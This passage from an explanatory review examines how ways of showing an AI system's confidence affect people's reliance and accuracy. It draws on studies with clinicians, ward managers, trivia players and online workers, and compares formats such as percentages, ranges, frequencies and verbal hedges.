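People also checked less often when the display gave a figure for each step. They clicked on a source link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty, and did fewer web searches. They may have felt that the display already gave them the information they needed. A doctor could judge the individual steps better than these participants, so the effect on professionals might be different.

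Showing the AI's certainty did improve accuracy in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 201 members of the public identified plants and animals in photographs, first alone and then with a ranked list of AI suggestions. Half of them also saw a percentage and a coloured bar beside each suggestion, showing how certain the AI was. Their final accuracy was 57%, compared with 52% for those who saw only the list. The two groups' confidence in their answers was almost the same (58% with the certainty information and 56% without).

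This gain may not carry over to professionals. The participants were right only 36% of the time on their own, while the AI system's first choice was right 59% of the time, so they could improve by following the system more closely. Even with the percentages, they did not do better than the system on average. An expert who already performs as well as the system needs to know when to disagree with it, which is harder.

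Among people who said they knew a lot about animals, those who saw percentages were less confident than those who did not, and their confidence matched their performance more closely. This kind of correction would have been useful to ward managers. The evidence for it is stronger here because the researchers could compare people's confidence with the right answers.

Explanations sometimes help more than probabilities. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 participants questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with help from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. Participants scored 48.5% when they saw only its answer, 47.0% with probabilities and 72.5% with written explanations from a language model. The explanations helped them both accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Readers can check each step of a logical argument against the text, which they cannot do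 with a probability. Other explanations, such as a heat map on an x-ray, are much harder to verify, so these results do not show that explanations are better in general.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

A badly calibrated confidence display can do harm by leading professionals to trust a tool too much or too little. In the invented calibration test described earlier, the tool gave about 96% confidence to 50 outputs, of which six were wrong. A doctor who trusted that figure would expect only two mistakes and might check too few results.

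A confidence display that understates a system's accuracy can lead professionals to rely on it too little. Suppose a tool shows 60% beside outputs that are right 90% of the time. A doctor who judges 75% of such cases correctly would reasonably decide alone, and would get 15 more cases wrong in every 100 than by following the tool. Without a figure, the doctor might have learned from experience that the tool was usually right.

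Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed misleading AI confidence in a trivia tournament. The 23 players were experienced competitors, but not professionals making decisions at work. For some questions, teams gave their own answer and then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. Nitrogen is correct, so a team that followed the higher score would have been wrong.

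When the players and an AI teammate disagreed, the confidence scores were almost no better than chance at showing who was right. One reason is poor calibration. Another is that an expert's disagreement is itself evidence that the AI system is wrong. In the earlier example, the system was right in 90% of cases overall but in only 61% of those where a good doctor disagreed with it. So even a well-calibrated score can be too high when a professional disagrees with the system, which is when they most need the score.

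The teams with AI still did better than the players or the AI systems alone, so a system with poor confidence scores can still be useful. But the players also relied on agreement between answers. When they started with a wrong answer and one AI teammate gave the same answer, they failed to adopt the other teammate's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making AI systems look more confident than they were improved people's accuracy. This could work if people tend to give AI advice too little weight, as the radiologists did.

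Nizri and colleagues tested a similar idea with 325 online workers, who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast or whether to approve a loan. Ordinary calibration greatly improved the forecasts. For rain, it cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8. But it had no clear effect on people's trust or on how closely they followed the predictions. Each person saw only 20 cases, so a gap of 8.9 points meant a difference of fewer than two outcomes, which would have been very hard to notice.

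The researchers then adjusted the calibrated figures for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The theory describes the perceived probability as:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, and γ measures how much people distort it. With the study's γ of 0.71, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. So the display would show about 90% to make people respond as if the chance were 79%. With this adjustment, people's actions followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone, but they did not report more trust.

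The study did not measure whether following predictions more closely led to better decisions. The adjustment could mislead a professional who uses the number in a calculation. For example, a doctor who treats only when the chance of disease is at least 85% should not treat a patient whose chance is 79%, but would do so if the screen showed 90%.

### Which format works best?

No format has a clear advantage, partly because few experiments compare several formats on the same task. Professionals have tested only some of the formats in the table below.

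| Format | Example | Evidence from professionals | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | "Malignant: 85%" | 28 breast cancer clinicians and 227 radiologists | Changed trust or reliance, without a clear gain in accuracy |
| **Range** | "4 to 8 nurses needed" | 16 ward managers and nurses | Many misread it, and confidence fell |
| **Past performance** | Last month's forecasts beside the actual figures | The same 16 people | No significant change in confidence or trust |
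| **Frequency** | "Right in 8 of 10 cases like this" | None reported | Helped people adjust their reliance |
| **Words** | "I'm not sure, but..." | None reported | Reduced reliance on wrong answers |
| **Warning of limits** | "This system can make mistakes" | None reported | Reduced excessive trust |

The frequency result comes from a 2024 skin cancer screening experiment by Cao, Liu and Huang, which Rollwagen and colleagues summarise. A frequency may be easier to understand than a percentage because it shows what is being counted. "Right in 8 of 10 cases like this" refers to past outputs, whereas "80%" could mean the chance of disease, the share of similar patients who were ill or the strength of the evidence.

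The way a model expresses doubt also affects how much people rely on it. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers more effectively than "there is an uncertainty, but...". They also cite research in which written warnings about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. But a doctor cannot tell from a general warning which answers to doubt, so the warning may reduce reliance on good and bad answers alike.

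Ranges may work better when people know how to act on them. The five Danish psychologists described earlier understood their tool's shaded shapes, and one had a simple rule for acting on overlaps. The ward managers had to work out for themselves what a wide band meant for the rota. The psychologists' task may also have been easier, because they were comparing a few treatments for one patient, while the managers had to follow a band across many days.

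Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing the static bands with simpler signals, such as colour-coded risk levels or a written warning when uncertainty is high. They also suggest linking the warning to an action. A manager might read, "Absences on Friday are hard to predict. Consider keeping one extra nurse on call." They have not yet tested this version. A fair trial would give the message to some wards and an ordinary forecast to others, then count the understaffed shifts and the nurses called in unnecessarily.
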